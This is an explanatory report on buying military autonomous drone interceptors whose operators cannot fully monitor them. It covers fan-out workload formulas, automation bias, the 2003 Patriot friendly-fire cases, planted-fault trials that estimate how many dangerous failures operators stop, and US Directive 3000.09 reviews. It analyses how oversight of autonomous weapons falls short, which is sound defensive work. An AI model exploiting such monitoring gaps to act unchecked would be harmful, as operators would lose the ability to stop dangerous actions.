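# Buying military autonomous systems that operators cannot fully monitor: disclosure, risk tolerance and approval

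## What is bought, who reviews it and why operators cannot watch everything

Military autonomous systems are vehicles, weapons and software that carry out tasks such as navigating, tracking or attacking without an operator directing each step. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Developers now produce much of the behaviour of such systems by training software on data or in simulation, and armed forces want to field them in numbers too large, or at speeds too high, for a person to follow. A defence authority therefore has to decide whether to buy a system when its developer cannot fully describe how it behaves and its operators cannot fully monitor it.

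US policy sorts these weapons by who picks the target. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let a person step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target or a specific group of targets. A weapon's category depends on the operator's orders as well as its engineering, so a change of orders could move the same weapon from one category to another. For example, the US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with the operator in a supervisory role, but its chief executive indicated in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, as Just Security noted.

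The purchase described here, including all its figures, is an invented example. A defence authority (the buyer) wants 40 small interceptor drones to protect an air base against attacking drones. One operator supervises all 40 from a console and can order any of them to break off, so the system is nominally operator-supervised. A company (the supplier) trained the flight software in simulation.

### A written rule and a trained policy

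A common way to steer an interceptor is a rule called proportional navigation. The onboard computer measures how fast the line of sight to the target rotates and turns the interceptor in proportion:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V the speed at which the two aircraft close on each other, ω the rotation rate of the line of sight in radians per second, and N a constant that engineers usually set between 3 and 5. With N = 4, V = 60 metres per second and ω = 0.1, the computer commands 24 metres per second squared, about two and a half times gravity. An engineer can work out the command for any input from that one line. The interceptor can still go wrong, for instance if its camera has locked on to a bird, but the engineer can trace the fault to the measurement or to the rule.

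A trained manoeuvre policy does the same job with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns sensor readings into flight commands. The developers build a simulator and choose a score, which might add points for a hit and deduct them for passing close to a friendly aircraft. A training program then sets the network's many constants (its weights) by running a very large number of simulated engagements and adjusting the weights so that commands that led to high scores become more likely. The finished policy may approach from behind, or hang back until another interceptor has forced the target to turn, though no programmer planned either tactic. Such tactics are learned behaviour, which means behaviour that results from training on data or in simulation rather than from a rule written by a programmer.

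The developer cannot list everything the policy will do, partly because there are too many possible inputs. If the policy took only ten sensor readings, each with 100 possible values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years. A camera image contains far more than ten readings. The developer also cannot predict the policy's behaviour by reading its weights, because they do not correspond to statements such as "turn away from friendly aircraft". A policy can come to depend on a regularity that holds in the simulator but not outdoors. And 40 interceptors react to one another, so a manoeuvre that is harmless for one may not be harmless for the group.

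Goussac and Boulanin (2026) wrote in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that evaluators find it hard to apply formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs of reliability, to machine-learning systems. Evaluators rely mainly on simulations and operational trials, which give a partial picture of how a system performs and fails. Engineers also struggle to trace a failure to its source when nobody can explain how an input led to an output.

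Testers can still sample the interceptors' behaviour, and engineers can surround a learned policy with programmed limits, such as a boundary beyond which the flight computer shuts off the attack. But the buyer needs to know which parts are learned, because different parts fail in different ways. Flight may not be the only learned part. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as part of the weapon system in its own right. A learned target recogniser can choose the wrong object, while a learned manoeuvre policy can fly the wrong path to the right one.

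### Where monitoring falls short

Monitoring capacity is how much of a system's activity its operators can observe, understand and correct in time. It can fall short for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The obvious problem is the number of systems each operator has to watch. Anduril has advertised "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator" (quoted in Just Security). An operator who divided attention evenly among 40 interceptors could give each only 1.5 seconds per minute, though adding operators would increase that time.

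They would not help much with time. If sensors detect an attacking drone at 1,500 metres and it flies at 50 metres per second, it arrives in 30 seconds (invented figures again). In that time the software has to classify the object, assign an interceptor and fly it there. The operator has only the time left to notice any mistake, work out what is wrong and send the order to break off, so even an operator watching a single interceptor could be too late.

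Russian electronic warfare also disrupts the radio links that remotely piloted drones depend on, and Goussac and Boulanin gave this as the reason Ukraine uses drones that can conduct part of an attack autonomously. Russia uses autonomy for the same purpose. According to Just Security, in February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming rules out radio control. Armed forces often buy autonomy so that a weapon keeps working after its link fails, so the operator may be least able to monitor the weapon when its software is doing the most.

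Finally, an operator with one vehicle, enough time and a perfect link may still not understand the display. A console that labels an object "hostile, 93 per cent" does not show what the figure is based on. A learned manoeuvre policy is also hard to judge, because the operator has no written rule to compare a manoeuvre with, and how strange or smooth it looks does not reliably show whether it is a mistake.

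### Who takes part, and when a buyer can still say no

Besides the buyer and the supplier, four people matter in the interceptor purchase. A tester checks whether the system meets the requirement, and may work for the armed forces or an outside laboratory. A legal reviewer determines whether the force could use the weapon lawfully. An approving official signs to accept the remaining risk. The operator sits at the console. These roles can merge. Combat units buy directly through Brave1, a Ukrainian state initiative with an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products, so the operators and buyer may belong to the same unit.

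Goussac and Boulanin divided a typical military purchase into six phases. Applied to the interceptors, the phases leave the buyer this much room:

| Phase | What happens | What the buyer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment of operational requirements | The force decides that the base needs protection against drones | Refuse at almost no cost; ask whether guns or jammers would do the job |
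| 2. Specification of technical requirements | The buyer turns the need into requirements that someone can test | Change the design cheaply: cap simultaneous attacks, require a break-off command and programmed boundaries |
| 3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders | Suppliers discuss their products and bid | Make information about training and known failures a condition of bidding |
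| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | The buyer compares bids and bargains | Demand trials and access while rivals still compete; negotiate design changes; reject every bid |
| 5. Contract and delivery management | The parties sign; the supplier delivers; the buyer tests and accepts | Before signature, add rights to information and changes; afterwards, enforce those rights and refuse a delivery that fails the agreed tests |
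| 6. Review | The force examines how the system has performed | Restrict or stop its use; pay for a redesign, or use any right to one in the contract |

The buyer's position is strongest in phases 2 to 4 and weakens sharply once the contract is signed. If nobody asks in phase 2 how many interceptors one operator can supervise, the buyer may not find out until phase 6. Goussac and Boulanin similarly argue that measures for responsible use are hard to add later if the specification omits them, and that the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. They also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, so that companies can design for it from the start.

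For software, the phases usually overlap and repeat, which is one of three strains on procurement that Goussac and Boulanin identified. Traditional purchasing is designed for requirements that stay fixed while a project moves from one formal stage to the next. But AI developers keep training, testing and retraining their systems, and some sell "AI as a service", a product with continuous updates. The contract largely determines whether each update can give the buyer a new chance to ask questions or refuse, or can change the interceptors' behaviour without a decision by anyone on the buyer's side.

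Armed forces also struggle to buy systems as quickly as AI develops. The US Air Force's F-35 programme took shape in the mid-1990s and made its first deliveries in 2011, whereas representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. Both companies sell to armed forces and gain from faster purchasing, but their complaint about slow purchasing has substance, because in Ukraine an adversary's countermeasures can cancel a technical advantage within months.

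The remaining problem is that testers cannot always work out why an autonomous system acted as it did. Acceptance tests were developed for aircraft, missiles and vehicles that respond in the same way to the same inputs and conditions, so testers could repeat a result and rely on it. When they cannot explain a system's behaviour, a pass in one set of conditions gives them less confidence about how it will perform in another. Procurement agencies must then either wait for firm evidence or decide what weaker evidence they will accept. Goussac and Boulanin argued that states do not have to choose between speed and responsibility, since quicker, more iterative purchasing can include checks at each decision point. They conceded that it "remains unclear" how the United States reconciles its review policies with compressed timetables.

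### Pressure to move faster

Since January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership has prioritized speed. In the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what its developers and users intend. He listed test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. In principle, the board could therefore waive a check that rests only on department policy.

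Hegseth also required the memorandum's lead projects to report on deployment speed every month. One of them, Swarm Forge, tests and scales new ways of fighting with AI. He wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum does help cautious buyers by requiring programme managers to insist on open interfaces, with enough documentation for another company to connect its own components. This documentation makes parts easier to replace, but it need not reveal how a learned component behaves.

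The pressure is more direct for counter-drone weapons, which include the 40 interceptors. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth told officials in a memorandum dated 5 November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". It is fair to make officials account for delay, since an undefended base can lose aircraft and people. The danger is that a reviewer's request for another month of trials goes on record as obstruction, with no matching record for approvals given on thin evidence. Planners of a new headquarters for drone warfare are also working to a timetable, and aim for a first operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

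Few staff are available to do the checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The GAO also surveyed ten officials who were building ten AI weapons and tools. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

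The Pentagon has also revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces choose what to attack. It approved the revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported in June 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that it includes a new chapter on the future. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the effects of an attack.

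Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement and the doctrine do not strictly conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the drafters were describing a possible future. The official did not say which decisions are critical. For the interceptors, the critical decision could be the order to activate the group, after which the software picks each target, or it could be each attack. The operator's workload differs greatly between the two. A buyer also has to consider that, after delivery, the force may use interceptors bought for one arrangement under the other.

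### The operator as a safeguard

Official standards rely on people in either case. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions about targets. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO members have agreed on appropriate levels of judgement and care. A reviewer applying these standards can find an operator and a break-off button in the supplier's description and conclude that the safeguard exists.

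How reliably the operator stops dangerous actions is a question of fact, and it greatly affects the risk. Suppose a review assumes that the operator will stop nine dangerous actions out of ten, but in practice the operator stops five. Half of the dangerous actions then go through instead of a tenth, causing five times the harm that the approving official believed to be the limit. This can happen even if the drones are no worse than the supplier claimed.

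It is also easy for nobody to check what the operator can really see and stop. The tester may try out the interceptors but not the person at the console, the legal reviewer may accept the supplier's description of the operator's role, and the approving official may rely on both reports. Unless the buyer assigns someone to check, each of them can reasonably believe that another has done it.

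## Measuring how much an operator can monitor

Before signing a contract, a buyer can use a few timings to estimate how much an operator can monitor, then check the estimate with operators at the supplier's console. The calculation comes from research on human-robot interaction and gives a rough upper limit on how many robots one person can run at once, known as the fan-out. If a supplier proposes 40 drones per operator and the fan-out is nine, the buyer has good reason to ask for more evidence. Estimating how many dangerous actions the operator would stop requires a further calculation and eventually a trial.

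### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts from the observation that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. For example, a simple robot told to drive in one direction makes good progress until it meets a tree. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring performance back above that minimum, including the time to work out what is wrong, decide what to do and give the order.

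Each robot therefore runs through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and occupies the operator for IT of it. One robot uses this fraction of the operator's time:

IT / (NT + IT)

The number of robots that would use all of the operator's time is the inverse:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an interceptor on patrol can go 120 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it (all figures for the interceptors are invented). During those 120 seconds, the operator can attend to 12 others, so the fan-out, the number of interceptors one operator can handle, is 13.

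This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time (WT), when a vehicle needs attention and does not get it. It may be in a queue behind another vehicle, or the operator may not have noticed the problem. The formula becomes:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

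With 5 seconds of waiting, the result is 120/15 + 1 = 9, so the operator can look after at most nine of the 40 interceptors. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of what an operator will manage. They cited several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Nine interceptors that each need 10 seconds in every 130 would keep an operator busy 69 per cent of the time, so even nine may be nearly too many. Forty would need 308 per cent of one operator's time, or slightly more than three people working without a pause.

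The buyer should measure these times itself, or at least watch the supplier do it. Olsen and Goodrich suggested starting a robot from random places with random goals and timing how long it stays above the threshold. Testers can also time the gaps between an operator's instructions, but those gaps depend on trust, because a suspicious operator steps in sooner. Interaction time is harder to measure because testers cannot tell whether a person looking at a screen is solving a problem or daydreaming. They can instead give the operator more robots than anyone could use and count, at intervals, how many are performing acceptably. If the count averages nine and the neglect time is 120 seconds, solving the formula for interaction time gives 120/(9 − 1) = 15 seconds, which includes waiting.

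Testers can also add robots until the group's performance stops improving. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood related the number of robots to activity time and interaction time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) puts the plateau in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task at about eight robots, but it also describes tasks with no plateau, so a buyer cannot reuse a number from a different task. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues treated the operator's free time as dependent on both the robot's autonomy and the interface, so the buyer needs timings from the console it will receive.

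Researchers still use the method. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, used it to choose fleet sizes for an experiment. In pilot studies, taking over a drone by hand occupied the operator for about 38 seconds, replanning a route for about 51, and a take-off after charging for about 5. Each drone required an interaction every 263 seconds on average, and half of these interactions were take-offs. With these figures, the formula gives roughly nine to twelve drones.

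A supplier can improve a system's fan-out without making the operator better able to monitor it. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot can be neglected for longer if it moves more slowly, and a lower performance threshold has the same effect. The buyer should therefore fix the threshold, the speed and the task before anyone measures how long the robot can be neglected.

### What the formula leaves out

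For a weapon, the most serious weakness of fan-out is how it defines performance. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot can have an excellent current score because it is closing rapidly on its goal, even as it heads into a dead end. An interceptor closing quickly on a friendly aircraft would also score well. Fan-out measures how many drones an operator can keep working, but a drone working smoothly on the wrong target may never appear to need help.

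The formula also relies on averages, so it does not account for alarms that arrive together. Suppose the operator has nine interceptors and each needs attention at random, on average 120 seconds after the last time. During any 10-second interaction, the chance that at least one of the other eight will start to need attention is about 49 per cent. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from timings of a single robot that an operator shared by ten robots would be busy for only 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". The problem is worse for the interceptors because they all run the same neural network. Low sun or an unfamiliar type of aircraft could mislead many of them in the same second. False alarms also take up time, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition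 of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticised the usual model for ignoring them.

Waiting can be much longer than the 5 seconds in the example. Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The time lost because participants had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds lost in queues. Not noticing problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

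When Cummings and Mitchell included the measured waiting time in the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. It fell by 36 per cent at the most automated level, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement close to the one for the interceptors. The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level. But the drop from 13 to nine interceptors is 31 per cent, less than any that Cummings and Mitchell calculated, which suggests that the invented waiting time of 5 seconds is optimistic. With 30 seconds of waiting, the fan-out would be four.

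The formula does not include vigilance either, which is the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long and mostly quiet watch. It treats an operator as equally quick in the sixth hour and the first minute. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that people lose track of a situation when they are bored and complacent as well as when they have too much to do. An air base may go for weeks without an attack, so a low workload score does not prove that an operator is monitoring well. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study by Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing, reports that workload never approached overload in any condition. In one trial, the workload estimate for routine tasks fell by almost 10 points between the first task and the third, on a scale where overload begins at 60. Participants may have been getting used to the job or paying less attention,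 and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes despite evidence against it, distorts the result in the supplier's favour. An operator who accepts every label at a glance has a very short interaction time. If the 10 seconds fell to one, the interceptors' fan-out would rise from nine to 21, although the operator would be checking almost nothing.

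### One commander and about 100 robots

Field exercises have been more encouraging. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They worked on one of the systems in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed air and ground robots around buildings. The robots had to find and respond to coded tags representing hostile fighters, explosives and valuable targets. On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and another 30 to 125 simulated ones.

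The commander could manage so many vehicles by rarely dealing with them individually. A typical order was to survey a building. Software then chose suitable vehicles, planned their routes and tried to clear any blockages, while people in the field watched for safety problems and changed batteries. One interaction served a whole group, so the interaction time per vehicle in the formula was very small.

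To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds and classed scores of 60 or more as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates were classed as overload, which is 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2).

The overload was concentrated in busy periods. On the day that distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and 70 of the 432 estimates (16.2 per cent) in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell came later in that shift and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the exercise had disabled and how many needed new batteries. An attack on the example air base lasts 30 seconds,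 so seven could take place one after another in that time.

The study also has limits that matter to a buyer. It had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the researchers used a model's average values for visual workload, even though people rely heavily on sight to find a misbehaving robot. Adams described the work as a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK", according to The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*.

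Adams and colleagues wrote that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) examines whether one operator can command more than 150 vehicles with another OFFSET system. But neither directing a swarm nor completing a mission requires the operator to catch a rare fault. A swarm can lose many robots and still succeed. In the Fort Campbell exercise, the missions went on even though hostile tags disabled large numbers of vehicles. One robot could also do something dangerous without affecting the mission's result.

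Most missions may also contain no fault to catch. Suppose that an interceptor starts a dangerous action once in 10,000 sorties, and that the force flies 12 successful missions with all 40 drones. There is a 95 per cent chance that none of those 480 sorties contains a dangerous action. An operator who ignored the drones throughout would then have the same perfect record as an alert one. Adams and colleagues' objective measures estimated workload, not how many faults the commanders would have caught.

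Newer experiments look at changes in workload as well as its level. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) is about swarms that grow and shrink. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes a simulated supervision job with periods of too little work, normal work and too much, ordered so that each possible change between levels occurred exactly once. In the light periods of one task, no pumps failed, while in the heavy ones at least two failed each minute and participants had to run everything by hand. An operator at a base faces a similar but abrupt change when a raid interrupts a quiet night, and a test that begins with the operator already warmed up would miss it.

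### The Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the system's performance. The Patriot units had mistaken one aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar and the other for a ballistic missile.

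The crews had little information. MIT Technology Review described a control station where the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen. The system also sends friendly aircraft a coded request to identify themselves, which could have exposed a wrong icon. But US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder aboard the Tornado, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, and the Defense Science Board found that the identification system in general had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Data from other radars often did not reach the batteries either. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the crew that fired on the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide.

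Their training also encouraged them to accept the icon. The Defense Science Board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Trusting it would make sense under heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question each target. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. In those conditions, even very accurate software is often wrong when it reports a missile. If it had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an illustrative rate), it would have made about four false reports alongside nine correct ones, so almost a third of its missile reports would have been false.

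Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, made the same point more bluntly to the Los Angeles Times. He said the coalition controlled the skies, so any aircraft there was almost by definition American or British. A crew trained to question the software could have used that fact. Central Command's investigators, however, concluded that the crew had fired in what it believed was self-defence and had followed existing procedures.

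These cases do not prove that automation bias caused the deaths. The Defense Science Board described complex chains of failures and said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. All three matter for the interceptors. Their operator has at most 30 seconds, half as long as the Patriot crew had when it fired on the Tornado, and will probably train mostly against simulated raids in which nearly every object labelled "hostile" is hostile.

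### From fan-out to the share stopped

The figure that the approving official needs is the share stopped, m, which is the fraction of dangerous failures that the operator notices and stops in time. For the interceptors, the buyer can build a first estimate from three factors:

| Step | Invented value |
|---|---|
| The operator is attending to the drone that fails | 9/40 = 0.225 |
| The operator recognises the fault | 0.8 |
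| The order to break off arrives in time | 0.5 |

m = 0.225 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.09

The operator would therefore stop nine dangerous failures in 100. The base's earlier system had one operator for each drone and an m of 0.9, so 10 in 100 would get through. Because 91 in 100 would get through with the new drones, they would have to fail far less often to be as safe.

The estimate crudely assumes that fan-out equals the number of drones the operator effectively watches and that each of the 40 is equally likely to fail. If the console reliably highlighted suspicious drones, the operator could look in the right place and the 0.225 would rise. But the highlighting might depend on a learned component, which could miss the same faults if it was trained in the same simulator. During a raid, an operator who needs 10 seconds per interceptor could deal with only three in 30 seconds, which would cut the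 first factor to 0.075 and m to 0.03. The factors also affect one another, because an operator in a hurry recognises fewer faults.

Even so, the calculation helps the buyer see how to raise m. Five operators with eight drones each would be within the fan-out of nine, and the first factor would rise to 1. But m would reach only 0.4, because extra staff do not make a fault easier to recognise or give anyone more time to act. To get much closer to 0.9, the buyer would also need a clearer display and more time between the first sign of a fault and the harm, which detecting attackers further out could provide.

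### A trial with planted faults

A trial can replace all three guesses with a measurement. Testers introduce dangerous failures without telling the operator when or in which drone, and count how many the operator stops before harm would occur. If the operator stops k out of n, the estimate of m is k/n. Testers can run most of the trial in a simulator connected to the real console, because planting dangerous faults in armed drones would be unsafe. The simulator should include the radio link's delay, which can make a stop order arrive too late to prevent harm.

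The operators should come from the unit that will use the system, because the supplier's engineers know it too well, as the OFFSET commanders did. The faults should include some that are hard to notice, such as a smooth approach to the wrong aircraft, as well as drones that visibly swerve. For each fault, testers should record separately whether the operator looked at the drone, recognised the problem and acted in time, because a single total would not show whether to change the staffing, the display or the timing.

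Testers also have to count the correct attacks that the operator breaks off, because an operator who stopped every interceptor would score a perfect m but leave the base undefended.

The hardest choice is how often to plant a fault. Operators who see one every ten minutes will start looking for faults and will catch more than they would on an ordinary night. Rare faults are more realistic but make the trial longer. If each of ten operators saw ten faults, one every eight hours, the trial would take 800 hours at the console. The buyer can begin with a shorter trial that uses frequent faults and treat the result as optimistic. If operators stop only a tenth of the faults even when they expect them, the buyer hardly needs the longer trial to reject an assumed m of 0.9.

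Testing more faults also makes the estimate of m more precise. If operators stop nine of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for m runs from about 4 to 16 per cent. If they stop two of 20, it runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. These intervals treat every fault as an independent test, and they should be wider if some operators are much better than others. Repeating the trial with 5, 10, 20 and 40 drones would show where m begins to fall. The buyer can ask for these trials while suppliers are still competing.

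## Deciding which reviews the system must pass

Under US policy, a new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before use. Some weapons with a supervising operator are exempt, and the 40 interceptors appear to be among them. So whether the operator can stop an attack in practice affects who must approve the purchase, as well as how much harm the drones may do. Lawyers must review the weapon whether or not it is exempt.

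The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The directive binds only the department, though other buyers can use it as a checklist. A foreign buyer should not assume that the Pentagon has reviewed an American-made weapon under the directive, because foreign sales go through separate procedures for technology security and disclosure.

### Which version applies

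A buyer must first find out whether the 2023 text is still in force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the best available guide. The buyer should check the Pentagon's directives website before starting and again before fielding, because the rules could change during the purchase.

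The update could loosen or tighten the rules. Trump told officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to monitoring capacity. If the new directive adopts this definition, figures such as the share stopped could become formal evidence.

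Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth on 12 June how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and what safeguards would protect civilians. He also warned that an adversary could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident abroad, because the host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. A week later he had received no reply, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

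The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Putting the testing rules into law would make them harder to set aside, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

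### Classifying the weapon

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The directive covers the interceptors because they use force against their targets. Their category depends on who or what selects those targets.

If the operator marks one flight of incoming drones and the interceptors attack only that flight, they are semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a "specific target group". If the operator instead orders them to attack any hostile drone within five kilometres, they are autonomous, because the software picks targets from a general class. If the console offers both modes, the buyer has to treat the whole system as autonomous.

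It can be hard to tell which category a weapon belongs to, even after an attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation that found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target, probably propane tanks. The drone's recovered computer cannot show what the operators intended. Under the US definitions, the drone would be semi-autonomous if they had chosen the station as the target and the software only refined the aim, but autonomous if they had chosen an area and left the software to decide what to hit.

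Analysts also disagree about where the weapon begins and ends. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argued that the updated directive should cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that commands other weapons. If software on the ground assigns the interceptor drones to targets, a review that covers only the drones could miss the component that makes the most dangerous mistakes. The drawback is that Bondar and Mande would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could bring in planning tools that only make recommendations.

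The Just Security article favours tightening the existing definitions over replacing them. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that definitions alone will not solve the harder problem of human control. Even before this is settled, a buyer can list every component that helps to choose a target and ask the reviewers to examine them together.

A buyer that works with allies has a further problem, because there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, March 2026). States agreed on some basic elements of one in September, according to Outlook India, and were due to discuss next steps in Geneva in November. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition close to the American one.

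### Appropriate human judgement

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum number of operators. It also does not require a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the earlier version, and it remains true of the 2023 revision. Reviewers should therefore not rely on a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

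The directive sets some conditions that testers can check. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. Operators must also be able to see the system's status and switch functions on and off.

People can also exercise judgement before an attack starts. A commander could activate the interceptors only when no friendly aircraft are flying, and limit them to targets below a certain height. An operator who never stopped an attack might still satisfy the directive, provided the interceptors reliably kept to those limits. But the commander has to know how the interceptors behave to choose the limits. If their learned target recogniser fails in low sun and nobody has told the commander, activating them at dawn involves little informed judgement.

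Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, although it accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process. Because there is no fixed standard, the reviewing officials decide what is appropriate in each case, which makes the process very important to a buyer.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon with no exemption goes through the review twice:

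| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the console, training and procedures let them do so |
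| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

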